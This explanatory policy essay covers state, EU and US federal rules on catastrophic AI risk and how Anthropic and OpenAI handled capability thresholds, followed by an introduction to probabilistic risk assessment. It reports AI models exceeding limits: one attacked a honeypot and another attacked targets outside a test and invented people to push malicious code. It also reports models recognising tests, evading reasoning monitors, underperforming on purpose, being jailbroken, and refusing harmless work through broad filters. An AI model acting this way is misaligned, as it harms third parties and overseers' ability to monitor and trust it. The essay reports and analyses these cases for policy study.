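SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

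On an ordinary reading, "foreseeable" excludes dangers that nobody could reasonably have anticipated, and "material" excludes trivial ones. Neither word requires the harm to be probable. Suppose a developer puts the chance that its model will help someone kill a million people at 1 in 10,000. The expected toll is 100 deaths, and most people would call that risk material. The standard is much like Britain's reasonable worst-case scenario, which also leaves out far-fetched extremes. But unlike the British standard, the statute sets no minimum probability, such as 1 in 100,000, so a court might have to decide how unlikely a harm must be before the risk is no longer material.

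The earlier RAISE bill had a narrower test that required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Few people would call a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm probable, so a developer could have ignored it. The amendments brought New York into line with California. Davis Wright Tremaine calls all three states' definitions of catastrophic risk virtually identical.

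The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for deciding whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The word "could" suggests a worst-case assumption, but the definition of catastrophic risk also includes likelihood. The statute therefore calls for considering both, and it lets the company choose the thresholds. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a similar duty in Illinois.

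SB 53's cyberattack clause limits the worst case by covering only attacks carried out without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal gang directed a model at every step and did a billion dollars of damage, the model's help would not count as a catastrophic risk unless the model had also evaded control. This is an odd gap, since many people worry about hackers using these models.

Developers may disregard information that the public can already get in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A company can therefore use a textbook as the baseline, but not a rival's chatbot. This prevents developers from arguing that each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, at least for the information a model provides.

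### Disclosure in the states

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework, to review its safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company, and to publish summaries of its assessments. The developer must also send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. The law doesn't forbid releasing a dangerous model, but it does cover internal use, which is an improvement on rules that start only at public release.

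Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts that the legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor to SB 53, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Under SB 53, a company's voluntary promises are legally binding while they remain in its framework. The company can weaken them if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. This gives a cautious company some reason to promise less than it intends to do.

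The fines are small for companies of this size, so bad publicity may well be the stronger deterrent. New York cut its maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California's cap is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits. Most of its law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit provisions take effect later, according to Wilson Sonsini. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* dates many of the substantive duties to 2028. An auditor may catch a company that ignores its own thresholds, but can't do much if the company set them too high.

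### From a scenario to a decision in the EU

The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025 (ALLAI, *GPAI COP Policy Analysis*, 2025), and a grace period on enforcement ended on 2 August 2026 (GPAI Safeguards). Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code. The code's safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025) gives much more detail than the state laws on how to decide what to do about a danger.

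Suppose a company that has signed the code wants to release a model with expert knowledge of virology. It has to go through these steps:

1. It identifies the risks and writes scenarios for each. Four are compulsory: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber attacks and harmful manipulation of people.
2. It models each risk, which means specifying the pathways to harm. For a biological attack, these might run from getting instructions to growing and releasing a virus. It also tests the model and gathers other evidence, such as past incidents and expert opinion.
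3. It estimates the "probability and severity of harm".
4. It compares the model with a set of risk tiers, adds a safety margin, and decides whether the risk is acceptable.
5. If the risk is acceptable, it may proceed. If not, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and go through the assessment again.

The company must define the tiers by capability and make them measurable. It may also use propensities or estimates of risk. At least one tier must lie above the model's present level. The company must also describe the safeguards each tier would require and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far.

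The safety margin allows for possible errors in the company's assessment. Suppose a tier begins at a test score of 60%, the model scores 52%, and similar tests have given scores up to ten points too low. The true figure could be 62%, so the company should treat the tier as reached. The code doesn't set a formula like this. It only requires an "appropriate" margin, but the company must consider weak elicitation, later gains in capability, and the chance that someone will get round the safeguards. This is one of the most useful provisions in the code, because when a model fails a test, the result gives only a lower bound on its ability.

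The code thus requires a company to examine the worst case, estimate likelihood, and take that estimate into account when it decides. But the estimate needn't be a number. Samwald and colleagues give "probability: unlikely" combined with "impact: high" as an acceptable form, and "unlikely" is no more precise than Anthropic's rating of "low".

The code also doesn't set a level of acceptable risk, whereas aviation regulators do. Two companies could estimate the same risk for similar models, and one could release its model while the other held back. Both might be following the code, provided each had justified its criteria. However, each company must send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the risk is acceptable and what conditions would make it unacceptable. The report must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when evaluators draw out the model's full abilities. Regulators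 can then see how much of the company's case depends on its safeguards, which are the part of the case most likely to fail.

The code also invokes the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet fully assess. Under this principle, companies should extrapolate current trends in adoption and research when they identify risks, which is a much weaker standard than maximin.

### The EU's hostile user and hostile model

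For misuse, the code bases its requirements on attackers of realistic strength. Evaluators must be at least as good at drawing out the model's capabilities as the attackers in the company's scenarios. If a scenario includes a well-funded group that could retrain the model, evaluators can't just ask the model questions. Safeguards must withstand jailbreaks and retraining to a degree that suits how the model is released, so a company that publishes a model's weights can't rely on refusals that a user could train away.

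The company may also consider the number, capacity and motivation of possible attackers. These affect how likely an attack is, which would not matter under a pure worst-case assumption. For theft of the weights, the code requires the company to plan for outside attackers, including a group roughly as strong as ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and major existing infrastructure for cyberattacks.

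Samwald and colleagues define loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Because this risk is on the compulsory list, even a company that thinks it absurd has to write scenarios for it and estimate its probability, though the company may then conclude that it is very unlikely.

Here the code gives more weight to propensity. Possible sources of risk include a model's tendency to seek power, resist changes to its goals or collude with other AI systems. Evaluators must minimise the chance that a model deceives them by underperforming. The security rules count AI models among the possible "insider threats", alongside disgruntled employees and spies. The company must therefore guard against a model that tries to copy its own weights outside the company, even if it has found no sign that the model would try.

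Comparing a model with others can lighten these duties. A company does not have to protect the weights of a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download, since a thief would gain little. It can also skip some outside testing if its model is no more dangerous than a "safe reference model". The reference model must have passed the full assessment or been on the market before the code was published, and there must be no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. These conditions make it harder for a series of small increases in risk to go unexamined.

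### The June executive order

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order almost entirely about cybersecurity. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify.

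The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The government helps choose those partners, so that defenders of critical infrastructure can use the model early. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

The order therefore selects models by capability alone, regardless of compute, revenue or the likelihood of an attack. This fits the scheme's purpose better than compute would, because a model that is very good at hacking matters to defenders however little compute it took to train. But the order covers only hacking ability, so a model that could help make a biological virus and was mediocre at hacking would fall outside it.

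Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the administration finished the framework by the August deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. Publishing the test questions could help attackers and let developers train for the test, which is a good reason to keep them secret. It is much harder to see why the rules about what follows from a result should also be secret.

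### Ten days later

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cyber defenders. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department ordered the company on 12 June to get a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to it. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

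The department used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a company immediately and without public consultation. It had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to Lawfare, this was the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of the reason. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Several found the same flaws, and every model tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code.

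If that is right, what Amazon found added almost no risk. But officials might reasonably have worried that the same method could get past the filter again, because the filter guarded a model that Anthropic itself considered better at hacking than any other. Anthropic replies that the method revealed none of those exceptional abilities. Anthropic has a stake in the matter, but outsiders could repeat the comparison with weaker models.

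On 26 June, the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. In a letter quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he had determined that "appropriate safeguards are in place". The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time, but also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

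### What standard did the government apply?

The two decisions suggest different standards. On 12 June, one narrow jailbreak seems to have been enough to take a model off the market, which would mean that the worst case alone determined the decision. Anthropic warned at the time that applying the same standard to the whole industry would essentially halt new releases, according to *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). The warning is self-serving but probably correct, because nobody knows how to make a model immune to jailbreaks.

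By 30 June, the government was evidently willing to accept some residual risk, since the new classifier did not block every attempt, but how much it would accept is unknown. "Appropriate safeguards" is as vague as OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize", though a developer at least publishes the procedure it uses to reach its judgement. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

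Anthropic has proposed a standard for scoring jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score each jailbreak on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's discovery would presumably score low on the first measure. The standard would not measure how many people want to use a jailbreak.

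The voluntary scheme has started to look less voluntary. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July the administration reportedly cleared it for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that after what happened to Anthropic, no company could treat such a request as optional. The think tank, a critic of the administration, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that without public rules a president could favour a friendly company or punish a hostile one, and nobody could prove it.

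It calls on Congress to create a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure and court review. It describes two bills introduced in 2026, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of these problems. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that in early November the administration declined to hand over key documents about its AI testing framework to the non-profit Protect Democracy Project, despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September after a freedom of information lawsuit.

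## What happened when models reached a threshold?

The law leaves most release decisions to developers, so the best evidence about worst-case rules comes from how developers have behaved under them. Anthropic faced such decisions with Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, and OpenAI did with Astra a few months later.

### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

When Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, it judged the model far enough below its weapons threshold to need only the baseline protections, ASL-2. But the model had improved on tasks that stand in for steps in making a biological weapon, so Anthropic decided to give its next top model the stronger ASL-3 protections even if it had not yet established that the model needed them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company wanted the protections ready before they became necessary and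 expected to need practice in running them.

The next model, Claude Opus 4, did clearly better than 3.7 Sonnet on some of the stand-in tasks, including ones about acquiring a virus, and some outside red-teamers found it "qualitatively" different from anything they had tested. These results suggested, but didn't establish, that Opus 4 could significantly help a person with a basic technical background make a weapon. But Anthropic's policy required ASL-3 protections unless the company had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold, and it could no longer do that. Anthropic released Opus 4 with the protections in May 2025 and continued testing, keeping the option of removing them if the model turned out not to need them.

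Experts had told Anthropic that making such a weapon is a long process that often fails, so an attacker would need help over many conversations. The company therefore concentrated on universal jailbreaks and did not try to stop the model from giving single facts, such as the chemical formula for sarin. Its classifiers were at first limited to detecting help with biological weapons. Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls to protect the weights, including a limit on how fast data could leave the systems that held them. Because the weights are a very large file, this limit would make copying them slow, and staff might notice the theft.

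Anthropic itself judged these measures adequate. A bug bounty let outsiders test how well the classifiers worked. They found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic found fixes for them. But the company kept the details of its threat scenarios secret to avoid encouraging attacks, so outsiders could not check whether it was defending against the right threats.

Anthropic also announced that it had ruled out the need for ASL-4, the next set of protections. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* objected that the company had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, but had not published a definition. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated. Under the newer policy, which had separate capability thresholds, Anthropic could rule out the need for ASL-4 without defining it. But the public could not tell what the company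 would have to do if its next model crossed the higher threshold.

### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human guidance. Anthropic expected attackers to want this ability badly and did not yet have safeguards that could reliably keep it from them.

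The company therefore limited the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, so they could fix their software first. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank IAPS, calls this "differential access". It is a sensible response to misuse if defenders can use the head start, but it makes the developer's claims hard to check. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quoted a sceptic who thought the announcement "smells overhyped" and complained that outsiders couldn't evaluate the model.

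The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. The research group Epoch AI later reviewed all the public evidence it could find. Its review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), separates two skills an attacker needs: finding a flaw and turning it into a working attack (an exploit).

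For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the same trend. Sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 had caused no disaster and that the two models got similar scores, though some of the comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview and many of the tests were too easy to separate the models.

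The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so people were also searching much harder. Older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, which is heavily audited software, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw. Epoch AI thinks the model's advantages in finding flaws were mainly that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at telling which flaws mattered.

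This mixed result supports the restriction more than it may seem to. If older models could already find flaws, a model that was much better at exploiting them gave attackers the ability they lacked. Epoch AI concluded that, with wide access, defenders would probably have had to repair software much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks. But it published the review on 11 June, two months after Anthropic's decision. In April, almost everyone had to rely on the word of the company and a few chosen testers.

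### Claude Fable 5, June 2026

On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had gone from judging all existing safeguards insufficient to releasing a model publicly.

The classifiers guarding the model had changed, but the underlying model had not become less dangerous. Anthropic expected users of Mythos 5, the same model without the hacking safeguards, to find it comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger.

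Fable 5 made no progress on Anthropic's hacking tests with the classifiers on, although nobody in those tests was trying to evade the classifiers. An outside partner sent it single harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and it complied with none of them. In a more demanding test, an automated attacker had 400 turns to get help with a short hacking task and could start again whenever the classifiers blocked it. Fable 5 resisted the attacker better than Anthropic's earlier public models did. The tasks were mostly simple, and Anthropic had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on more realistic ones.

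Anthropic also had new reasons to worry about biology. Mythos 5 outperformed sophisticated protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a skill useful for gene therapy but also for designing dangerous viruses. Anthropic was no longer certain that blocking a narrow set of weapons questions was enough, so its filter covered most of biology and chemistry. It wanted to release Fable 5 quickly "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards".

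Most users were probably better off with a quick release and broad filters than with a longer wait, and Anthropic planned to give some biologists fuller access within weeks. Anthropic again decided for itself that the safeguards were strong enough. Three days later, the federal government forced it to suspend both models.

### Astra, August 2026

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from its evaluations of Astra, an unreleased model, that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability, the highest level in its framework. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced this the next day. The company paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggested this could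 be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing work on its own model because of cyber risks.

It is hard to say how much of the slowdown the threshold caused. OpenAI also paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, but that was after another of its models broke into Hugging Face. On 18 August, OpenAI cited both the break-in and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. Its largest planned training run and many other Astra workloads were still on hold then. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements.

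By 1 September, OpenAI had enough evidence to confirm the Critical level. Astra scored 100% on a public test of writing exploits, but this was weak evidence because the model may have seen the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then remembered a different one and used that. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 newer flaws, and Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test.

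The most persuasive evidence came from laboratory attacks on real, widely used software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and standard tools, then supervised without offering ideas. Astra broke out of a browser's protections in 29 hours. The experts then found that this version lacked some of the usual defences, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. It also took full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

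Irregular, an outside security company, tested Astra on 226 challenges based on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have used the lack of a successful attack to argue for a lower rating, but it chose the more cautious reading and released Astra on 3 September with more safeguards.

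### What Astra's safety figures measured

OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of hacking jailbreaks (95% confidence interval 88.4% to 94.4%), while the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% (53.9% to 64.1%). The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But both figures are for the model alone, without the classifiers that guard the finished product. OpenAI used other AI systems to write the prompts, and had instructed those systems to defeat earlier GPT models.

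The older model was therefore bound to do badly. It refused only 5.8% of a similar set of high-risk biology prompts, compared with 97.3% for Astra, but this does not show that it normally answers 94% of dangerous biology questions. The comparison shows that OpenAI fixed many known weaknesses. It also suggests that Astra has some resistance to new attacks, because half of the prompts came from an attacking system that OpenAI had not used in training.

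OpenAI let its own red team see Astra's written reasoning and the rules its safeguards follow, to get a better idea of what a determined attacker could do. The team found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help write exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four private companies also attacked the safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. This result is more reassuring than the 91.5% figure because it covers the model and its safeguards together.

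The other prominent figure comes from a test for misalignment. OpenAI gave models some of the hardest tasks from a hacking benchmark and planted a "honeypot", a second copy of the answer in nearby infrastructure that the model had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol went after the honeypot in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. The system card gives 55.4% for Sol, and a slightly updated version of the test later gave 59.6%. OpenAI ran both models without their cyber safeguards and instructed them to develop exploits, so the figures don't describe ordinary use.

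The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts at the task had failed. When the instructions did not mention whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. For example, it wrote malicious code for an open-source project and invented people to help get it accepted. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often suspected that the environment was simulated, and the institute couldn't tell how much this affected the model's behaviour.

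Astra may therefore respect boundaries much better than its predecessor but still cross those that nobody has stated clearly. OpenAI warned that the honeypot test covers only two planted services and can't establish how Astra would behave elsewhere. It expanded these caveats on 9 September, six days after the release.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to test Astra. At the highest reasoning setting, the model mentioned being tested in 50.6% of samples. Apollo concluded that low rates of bad behaviour were not substantial evidence either way, given this awareness and the short testing period.

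OpenAI's second safeguard, monitoring the model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, was also weaker than before, because Astra could control that reasoning much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In one comparison of passages of similar length, Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning 60.9% of the time, against 16.1% for the older model. It could also underperform on a test without being caught when told to do so.

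OpenAI was still confident enough to release Astra because the model had respected restrictions more in its alignment tests. But a model that often recognises tests may behave better in them than elsewhere. If Astra does, monitoring matters more, and the monitors had become less reliable. OpenAI stressed that it had seen the evasion mostly when it told the model to evade. This is relevant to how likely Astra is to evade monitoring unprompted, but OpenAI had said it needed monitoring in case the model's alignment failed.

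### Friction and overhead

OpenAI initially allowed only a small group of testers to use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, and planned to admit more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The restriction affected some legitimate work. Defenders often write a harmless demonstration of an exploit to check whether a flaw is real. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks with its standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue access.

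Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might also pause or stop work unrelated to hacking, including long tasks by agents. ChatGPT users could review a flagged action and perhaps continue, but a task running through the API would stop. SecureBio found that Astra allowed 95.3% of harmless biology requests, down from 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but also refused more of the requests it should refuse.

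Monitoring also takes a lot of computing. OpenAI estimated in August that it added roughly 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models, with large variations between tasks. Constantin called this "a fifth of the machine", but the estimate applies only to research, not to all of OpenAI's computing. OpenAI described the cost of monitoring customers' use only as significant.

### The three decisions compared

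| Model | What the company found | First response | Time until general release | Who judged the safeguards sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | It could not rule out the weapons threshold | Immediate release with ASL-3 protections | No known delay | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Its safeguards could not reliably prevent misuse for hacking | Access for selected defenders | Nine weeks, for the comparable Fable 5 | Anthropic |
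| Astra | It could not rule out Critical hacking ability, then confirmed it | A pause in work that failed new security rules | 27 days after the first warning | OpenAI's leaders, advised by its Safety Advisory Group |

In every case, the company acted differently because its model had reached a threshold. Anthropic added protections to Opus 4 that the model may not have needed, and it gave up nine weeks of general sales of Mythos Preview. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI interrupted development as well as release, though it might have done some of this anyway after the Hugging Face break-in.

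None of the delays was long. Opus 4 apparently had no delay because Anthropic had started work on the safeguards before it needed them, which is a good argument for acting on early warnings. Astra's true delay is unknown because OpenAI had not published a release date, so the 27 days may include time it would have spent on testing anyway.

The companies also made the final judgement themselves each time. OpenAI's advisers and leaders relied on an internal report, and the system card is a public summary that leaves out details useful to attackers. The outside testers supplied evidence, some of it unfavourable, but had no vote in the decision. Once a model is on sale, anyone can attack its safeguards, as Amazon's researchers soon did with Fable 5. Outsiders have a much harder time checking what happens before release. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration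 of its plan to delay Astra, but the public had to rely on the company's account of which work it had paused and when it resumed.

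## How would a probabilistic risk assessment judge the same model?

OpenAI released Astra after deciding that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm, a standard with no numerical limit. Engineers who certify aircraft or reactors have to be more specific, and they use probabilistic risk assessment. They break an accident into steps, estimate the probability of each, and combine the estimates into an overall risk to compare with a stated limit. For an AI model, the finding that it could help someone make a weapon would be only one input. Assessors would also need to know how many people are trying to make one, how often they would succeed without the model, and how often the safeguards would stop them.

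### From a scenario to a number

Suppose a developer has a model that could help people make a biological weapon. Assessors start with a scenario in which 50 groups a year attempt an attack. All figures in this example are illustrative. Each group has to design a method, produce the agent and release it. Without the model, a group has a 10% chance of completing the design. If it does, it has a 5% chance of producing the agent, and then a 20% chance of releasing it effectively. Its overall chance of success is 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.20, or 0.1%. If the model doubles the chances at the first two steps but can't help with the third, the overall chance rises to 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.20, or 0.4%.

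An *event tree* sets out this kind of calculation. It starts with an event, such as a group deciding to attack, and branches at each step into success and failure. The probability at each branch must account for the earlier steps, because a group skilled enough to design a method is more likely than most to be able to produce the agent.

A *fault tree* works backward from a bad outcome to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Suppose an attacker gets the model's help only if a filter misses the request and monitoring then fails to catch the account. If the filter misses 20% of attackers and monitoring misses half of those, 10% get help and the safeguards block the other 90%. If each attacker also has an independent 2% chance of obtaining a stolen copy of the model, the share who get help rises to 1 − 0.90 × 0.98, or 11.8%.

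Assessors then estimate severity, for example in deaths per successful attack. This step is a problem if the scenario is human extinction. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety arguments for advanced AI, points out that the severity of an existential catastrophe would appear to be infinite. Any probability above zero would then give an infinite expected loss, so a careful developer and a reckless one would get the same result. Assessors can avoid this problem by setting a limit on probability alone.

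All of these figures are uncertain, so assessors give each one a range and usually run a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value from each range, calculates the risk, and repeats this thousands of times. The results show how likely the risk is to exceed the limit.

### The same model at 90% and at 95%

Without safeguards, the model adds 50 × (0.4% − 0.1%) = 0.15 successful attacks a year, or about one every seven years. Suppose the limit is 0.01, or one every hundred years.

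| Share of cases in which safeguards block the model's help | Added successful attacks a year | Is the risk within the limit of 0.01? |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.15 | No |
| 90% | 0.015 | No |
| 93.3% | 0.01 | Just |
| 95% | 0.0075 | Yes |

A capability threshold would treat all four rows alike, because the model is the same in each and quadruples an unhindered attacker's chance of success. The risk assessment distinguishes between them, which helps the developer decide whether its safeguards are enough. But its conclusion depends on whether the safeguards block 90% or 95% of cases, and red-teaming can't yet show what share of real attackers they would stop.

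The verdict also depends on the other inputs. With 90% blocking, the model would meet the limit if there were 33 attacks a year instead of 50. Uncertainty can also change the verdict, even if the best guess stays the same. Suppose the most likely number of attacks is still 50, but the number could be as low as 10 or as high as 210. Risk modellers often estimate the average as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6, which here is 70. At 95% blocking, the added risk is then 0.0105, and the model fails.

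### From WASH-740 to WASH-1400

Nuclear engineers began with the worst case. In 1957, Brookhaven National Laboratory produced WASH-740, a report for the US Atomic Energy Commission on what a major accident at a large reactor could do. WASH-740 assumed that half of the reactor's radioactive fission products escaped and that the wind carried them towards a city about 30 miles away. It estimated up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion of property damage.

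They thought such an accident extremely unlikely but had no sound way to calculate its probability. The experts they consulted guessed between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion per reactor per year. People at opposite ends of that range could reasonably have disagreed about whether to build reactors at all, and the report gave no basis for choosing between the figures. When researchers revised the study in the mid-1960s, they found a more severe worst case because reactors had become larger, and the Commission withheld the results until 1973.

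The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, or WASH-1400, estimated the probabilities that the 1957 study lacked. A team led by Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at MIT, traced how pumps, valves, power supplies and operators could fail in combination. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the study as the first large-scale use of fault and event trees to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. The team put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year and concluded that most meltdowns would kill few people or none. The worst accident it considered would kill about 3,300 people soon afterwards, almost the same number as in the 1957 study, but the team put the probability of that accident at about 1 in a billion per reactor per year.

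Critics focused on how confident the team was in its probabilities, which it said could be wrong by a factor of about five in either direction. In 1978, a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over reactor regulation, that these error bounds were "greatly understated". The group could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. Data were scarce, and it was hard to model human error or a single cause, such as a fire, that disables several systems at once. In January 1979, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary.

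But the reviewers approved of the method, and the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania soon showed why. In March 1979, a reactor there partly melted after a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. Designers had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe, while Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk. The study was much better at finding weak points than at estimating the total risk, and the same may be true of risk assessments for AI.

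### Fixed rules beside the odds

Nuclear regulators kept their older rules when they adopted probabilistic risk assessment. A plant must still withstand a set of specified accidents, its safety systems must work even if any one component fails, and several barriers must stand between the fuel and the public. When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided in 1995 to use risk assessment more widely, it said the method should complement these requirements.

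There are good reasons to keep both. A fault tree includes only the failures that someone thought of, but a second barrier may also stop one that nobody foresaw. Fixed rules are also easier to enforce. An inspector can check that a backup pump exists and works, but can't tell by looking at a plant whether its chance of a meltdown is 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 2,000.

Aviation combines the two approaches in much the same way. Under US guidance, failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) converts this to one catastrophic event in 114,155 years of flying. European rules for large aeroplanes also require that no single failure, however improbable, can cause a catastrophe.

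Some regulators set two limits instead of one. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Under such a system, an operator whose risk falls between the limits typically has to keep reducing it until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. An AI developer under this kind of rule that met the upper limit with 95% blocking would still have to reach 97% if it could do so at little cost.

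*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and finds that all five combine fixed guarantees with probabilities. The paper argues that AI should do the same, but that developers can't yet offer such guarantees. Engineers design an aircraft part by part, so they can show that certain failures are impossible or harmless, whereas AI developers train a model without specifying its internal parts. The paper therefore calls for research into provably safe AI systems.

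Developers can adopt simpler fixed rules without waiting for such proofs. For example, they could require two independent safeguards for any model that can help make a weapon, without understanding how the model works inside. A capability threshold that triggers specified protections is already a rule of this kind.

### Risk models for AI

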